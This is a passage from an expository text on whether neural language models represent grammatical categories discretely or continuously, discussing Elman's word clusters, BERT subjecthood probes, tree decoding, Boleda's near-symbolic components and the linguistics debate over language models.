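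Discrete formalisms can allow for degrees. A grammar can give one tree a probability of 90% and another 10%, and these probabilities vary continuously even though the trees don't. This removes part of the supposed mismatch with continuous vectors. Cases where the categories themselves seem to blend remain difficult.

### Word classes in a small network

Embeddings are called continuous because the space they lie in is continuous. A network computes vectors only for words in actual sentences, though, and these vectors could form tight groups with none in between.

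*Finding Structure in Time* (Elman, 1990) gave an early demonstration of such groups. Elman trained a recurrent network, which processes one word at a time and keeps a memory of its previous state, to predict the next word in 10,000 computer-generated sentences. The sentences were two or three words long and used a vocabulary of 29 words, such as "cat", "chase" and "cookie". Each word's input vector had a single 1 in a position reserved for that word, so the inputs contained no information about word classes.

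After training, Elman recorded the network's 150 hidden values for each word in the text and averaged them over all occurrences of the same word. A cluster analysis, which repeatedly joins the closest points or groups, produced this hierarchy:

```
verbs   never with an object
        sometimes with an object
        always with an object
nouns   animate     humans
                    animals (large, small)
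        inanimate   food
                    breakable things
                    others ("car", "book", "rock")
```

Each class occupies a region of the space, and its subclasses occupy smaller regions inside it. Elman calls the hierarchy "soft" because some regions can be far apart while others have less distinct borders. A single vector can also carry information about both a word's class and its context. For example, the vectors for "boy" at the start of a sentence mostly formed a different subgroup from those at the end.

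Averaging could have produced some of this structure. Tony Plate pointed out to Elman that nouns follow similar words, so their average vectors would be similar even without any learning. Elman therefore clustered the individual occurrences as well, and found the same tree with finer branches. He also replaced "man" with an invented word, "zog", and ran the new text through the network without further training. "Zog" took the place of "man" in the tree. Because the network had never learned anything about the word, its position must have come from the surrounding words, which shows how much context contributes to the averages. Repeating the analysis on an untrained network would have been a useful control.

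Elman's experiment shows that a network can develop noun and verb regions without being given word-class labels. His program built its sentences from discrete classes, and none of its words was part noun and part verb, so the experiment can't show how a network treats borderline cases.

### Subjects that are only partly like subjects

In *Deep Subjecthood*, Papadimitriou, Chi and colleagues (2021) looked for borderline cases between subject and object in multilingual BERT. For each of 24 languages, they trained a small network with one hidden layer to tell subjects from objects. They used 1,012 nouns of each kind per language, taken from active sentences that had both a subject and an object, such as "The dog chased the lawyer". At layers 7 to 10, accuracy was above 90% for most languages. At layer 10, a network trained on one language averaged 83% on the others, so the distinction takes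 a similar form across languages.

They then tested the classifiers on nouns that weren't in the training data. Languages differ in how they treat the subject of a verb without an object, as in "The lawyer laughed". English treats it like the subject of a verb with an object, using "she" in both "she laughed" and "she chased him". Basque is ergative, meaning it gives this noun the same case as an object. Hindi and Urdu partly do the same.

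In most languages, the classifiers usually labelled these nouns as subjects. Classifiers trained on Basque, Hindi or Urdu labelled them as objects more often, even when tested on other languages. The training sentences never contained such nouns, so the vectors of ordinary subjects and objects must reflect how each language separates the two categories. But the shift was only partial. Papadimitriou and colleagues suspect that the many non-ergative languages in BERT's training data made its representations of ergative languages more like those of non-ergative ones. Their study also included only three languages with any ergative marking.

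The classifiers' probabilities also depended on meaning and form. Among nouns with the same role, the classifiers gave animate ones a 16% higher probability of being subjects, and nouns in a case typical of agents a 15% higher probability. Subjects of passive sentences, such as "The lawyer was chased by a cat", received probabilities between those of other subjects and objects. Papadimitriou and colleagues conclude that BERT encodes subjecthood as a matter of degree. This agrees with linguists who define a typical subject as a noun that both performs the action and is the topic.

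A graded output can also come from several discrete features. Suppose the vectors contain one feature that is +1 for subjects and −1 for objects, and another that is +1 for animate nouns and −1 for inanimate ones. Subjects are more often animate, so a classifier may learn to use both. If it gives the first feature a weight of 2 and the second a weight of 0.5, the probability of "subject" is

$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(2s+0.5a)}},$$

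where $s$ and $a$ are the two features. An animate subject gets 92% and an inanimate one 82%, although $s$ is the same for both and has no intermediate values. Passive subjects could end up in the middle for the same reason, because they have the grammatical position of a subject but the role of an object.

The published results for passives are also averages, one for each pair of training and test languages. An average of 50% could mean that every noun was near 50%, or that half were near 0% and half near 100%. The probabilities for individual nouns would distinguish the two cases. Erasing animacy from the vectors before training the classifier would test whether a sharper subject feature remains.

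### Discreteness that comes from decoding

A method that turns vectors into trees can make the vectors look more discrete than they are. The minimum spanning tree algorithm returns a tree for any set of distances, even those from an untrained network. A probe's output is therefore evidence that the vectors contain a tree only to the extent that it matches the treebank.

The algorithm's output also doesn't show which decisions were close. Suppose a probe's squared distances are 1.0 between "cats" and "cities", 1.4 between "cats" and "chase", and 1.45 between "cities" and "chase". The spanning tree correctly links "chase" to "cats". If the squared distance between "cities" and "chase" falls to 1.35, the tree links "chase" to "cities" instead. This change of 0.1 reduces the number of correct arcs among the three words from two to one.

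One can keep the information about close decisions by giving every possible tree a probability based on its total length $\ell(t)$:

$$p(t)=\frac{e^{-\ell(t)/\tau}}{\sum_{t'}e^{-\ell(t')/\tau}}.$$

The constant $\tau$ determines how strongly shorter trees are favoured. With $\tau=0.1$, the three possible trees have these probabilities:

| Links in the tree | Length before | Probability before | Length after | Probability after |
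|---|---|---|---|---|
| cats–cities, cats–chase (correct) | 2.40 | 62% | 2.40 | 37% |
| cats–cities, cities–chase | 2.45 | 37% | 2.35 | 62% |
| cats–chase, cities–chase | 2.85 | 1% | 2.75 | 1% |

The probabilities change gradually with the distance, while the single best tree switches abruptly when the distance passes 1.4. A researcher would have to fit $\tau$ to data, for example so that trees assigned a probability of 62% are correct about 62% of the time.

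Labels behave the same way, because the polar probe always assigns the label with the closest prototype. If the prototypes are (1, 0) for subjects and (0, 1) for objects, an arc at (0.71, 0.70) is labeled a subject and one at (0.70, 0.71) an object, although the two are almost identical. Treebanks are also discrete, because annotators must give each "following" a single label. If a probe puts a borderline use exactly halfway between verb and preposition, the scoring does not reward that intermediate position.

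Decoding can impose discreteness, but this doesn't prove that the vectors lack it. A computer's memory stores zeros and ones as continuously varying voltages, and its circuits treat every voltage within a certain range as the same value. With tensor products, vectors can in principle encode an exact tree.

Trained networks can learn discrete systems as well. Servan-Schreiber, Cleeremans and McClelland (1988), in *Learning Sequential Structure in Simple Recurrent Networks*, trained an Elman network on strings from a finite-state grammar, which generates strings by moving between a fixed number of states. The network could learn to recognise the grammar's strings perfectly. Its hidden vectors encoded the path taken through the grammar as well as the current state. An embedding can therefore encode a discrete category exactly and still vary continuously for other reasons.

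### Gaps and sudden switches

One way to test whether a category is discrete in the vectors is to look for gaps. If subjects and objects form two separate groups, plotting all nouns along the line that best separates them should show two peaks with few nouns between. The sample has to include borderline cases, such as passive subjects or words like "following", because leaving them out would create an artificial gap. The plot should also use the original vectors or a linear map of them, since a method like t-SNE can exaggerate the space between groups.

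Gaps show only how the vectors are distributed. Whether the network treats a category as discrete depends on what its later layers do with intermediate vectors. One could blend the vector for "cat" with the vector for "cats",

$$h_\alpha=(1-\alpha)\,h_{\text{cat}}+\alpha\,h_{\text{cats}},$$

and measure how the probability of "chase" rather than "chases" changes as $\alpha$ goes from 0 to 1. A sudden switch would suggest that the network sorts subjects into singular and plural.

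The probability alone can mislead, because a model's last step turns differences between scores into probabilities with an S-shaped function. Suppose the difference between the scores of "chase" and "chases" rises at a constant rate from −8 to 8:

| α | Score difference | Probability of "chase" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −8 | 0.03% |
| 0.25 | −4 | 2% |
| 0.4 | −1.6 | 17% |
| 0.5 | 0 | 50% |
| 0.6 | 1.6 | 83% |
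| 0.75 | 4 | 98% |
| 1 | 8 | 99.97% |

Two thirds of the change in probability happens between 0.4 and 0.6, even though nothing inside this network has a threshold. The score difference is therefore a better measure. If it stays near −8 until α reaches a value such as 0.5 and then jumps to 8, the abrupt change comes from the network itself. Blended vectors may also be unlike any that the network normally produces, as Tucker and colleagues suspected of their strongest interventions, so it would be useful to compare them with the vectors of words that are ambiguous in number, such as "sheep".

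### Formalisms as approximations

If vectors match a formalism only roughly, the formalism could still describe them correctly at a higher level. Paul Smolensky, who devised the tensor product representation, defended this position in the 1980s. He compared symbolic rules to Newtonian mechanics, which describes large objects well even though quantum mechanics describes what happens underneath. Elman cites him to support the related idea that a network's representations can work as if built from parts without literally containing them.

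The structural probe's results fit this position well. The squared lengths of arcs in BERT-large are only approximately 1, but close enough for a spanning tree to recover most of the links. The approximation is also useful, because a tree with six arcs summarises the 21 distances between seven words.

An approximation should come with an account of where it fails. Newtonian mechanics fails for very small and very fast objects, and physicists can calculate by how much. The known failures of dependency trees are also systematic. Arc lengths differ between relations, and probes recover a relation less well when its heads are diverse. But no theory yet uses these patterns to predict when a network will depart from the tree. It is also unclear how much the probe itself causes the failures.

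### Near-symbolic parts in a continuous network

Boleda (2025), in *LLMs as a synthesis between symbolic and continuous approaches to language*, argues that networks combine discrete and continuous coding. She starts with their non-linear functions, such as the sigmoid, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. Inputs of −0.5 and 0.5 become 0.38 and 0.62, so they remain clearly different. Inputs of 6 and 8 both become more than 0.99, so the difference almost disappears and the output is nearly binary. Attention in a transformer has a similar property. If one of two words scores 8 points higher than the other, it gets 99.97% of the weight they share.

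Boleda expects networks to use both discrete and continuous modes because language needs both. Agreement is mostly discrete, so "a student are" is wrong. But "a group of students" can take "is" or "are", because the noun is singular but its meaning is plural. The difference between "fast" and "swift" is even harder to state as a rule.

She supports her view with research on parts of networks:

- In a translation model that predates transformers, changing one neuron's value for the word "supported" turned the French translation from past tense ("a appuyé") to present ("appuie").
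- In BERT, one attention head links possessives to their nouns. In one sentence it connects "its" to "plant" across five other tokens.
- GPT-2 small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Some attention heads detect that "John" occurs twice, others block the repeated name, and others copy the remaining one.

The degree of discreteness varies. The translation model spread gender and number over more neurons than it did tense. Many parts of a network also have several functions. According to one analysis, this is true of about 90% of the attention heads in GPT-2 small. When researchers disabled the heads that copy the name, backup heads partly took over. Boleda considers it significant that some heads still have a single function, since nothing forces a network to work that way.

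Boleda's definition of "near-discrete" is a weak point. She applies the term when one small part of a network has an interpretable, causal role in handling one linguistic property, such as tense. This establishes where the information is, but not whether it is discrete. A single neuron that tracked how animate a noun is, on a scale from stones to people, would meet the definition, while a strict division into singular and plural could be spread over hundreds of neurons. The change from "a appuyé" to "appuie" doesn't show that the information is discrete either, because a translation has to contain one form or the other. One would need to know how the two forms' scores changed with the neuron's value. Boleda acknowledges that her definition is fuzzy and presents it as a starting point.

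Behavioural evidence from the models is mixed. Graichen and colleagues analysed 1,557 accuracy scores from 76 studies that didn't use standard benchmarks. Accuracy was above average for word classes and agreement, which are among the most discrete parts of grammar. It was below average for negation and argument structure, which depend more on meaning, but also for hierarchical structure, which formalisms treat as fully discrete.

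### Categories that linguists don't have

The vectors may also contain structure that linguists have no name for. A probe trained on UD can't reveal it, but methods that don't depend on labels have given some hints. For example, clusters in multilingual BERT split some UD relations and merged others.

This affects what we can conclude from agreement between models and linguists. *Finding Structure in Language Models* (2024) suggests that if language models form abstractions similar to those of linguists, the linguists' abstractions may be the "correct" ones. This inference is reasonable only if the method could have produced a different result. The results for ergative languages meet this condition better than most probing results, because the classifiers could have grouped the subjects of verbs like "laughed" with either the subjects or the objects of transitive verbs.

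Linguists disagree about whether their theories should be the standard for judging language models. In *How Linguistics Learned to Stop Worrying and Love the Language Models* (2025), Richard Futrell and Kyle Mahowald defend the use of language models in the study of human language. *Large language models have learned to use language* (2025), a commentary on that paper, says that judging models by how well they follow one particular theory is "self-serving and unscientific". *Not-So-Strange Love* (2026) argues that language models and generative theories are more compatible than they appear. Futrell and Mahowald respond to the commentaries in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026), calling for a broader research programme that takes up their critics' concerns.

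*Large language models are not about natural language* (2025), one of those critiques, makes an argument close to the one from mismatch. It considers the models useless for linguistics because they are probabilistic and analyse "flattened" strings of words, whereas a linguistic theory should describe the system behind the strings. But as Manning points out, a probabilistic model can assign probabilities to trees and other hidden structures. Training on strings also doesn't determine what the vectors encode, since probes recover many more arcs from trained networks than from untrained ones that receive the same strings. The commentary further claims that children learn language from far less input and in different stages. That claim concerns how well the models represent human learners, which probes can't test.

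Finding an unfamiliar category is easier than showing that the model uses it. Multilingual BERT's separate clusters for adjectives before and after the noun, for example, could reflect a grammatical distinction or just word order. One test would be to move an adjective's vector from one cluster to the other without changing the sentence. If the model's predictions changed in the same way for many adjectives, and changed more than after a random shift of equal size, that would be evidence that the model uses the distinction as a grammatical category.
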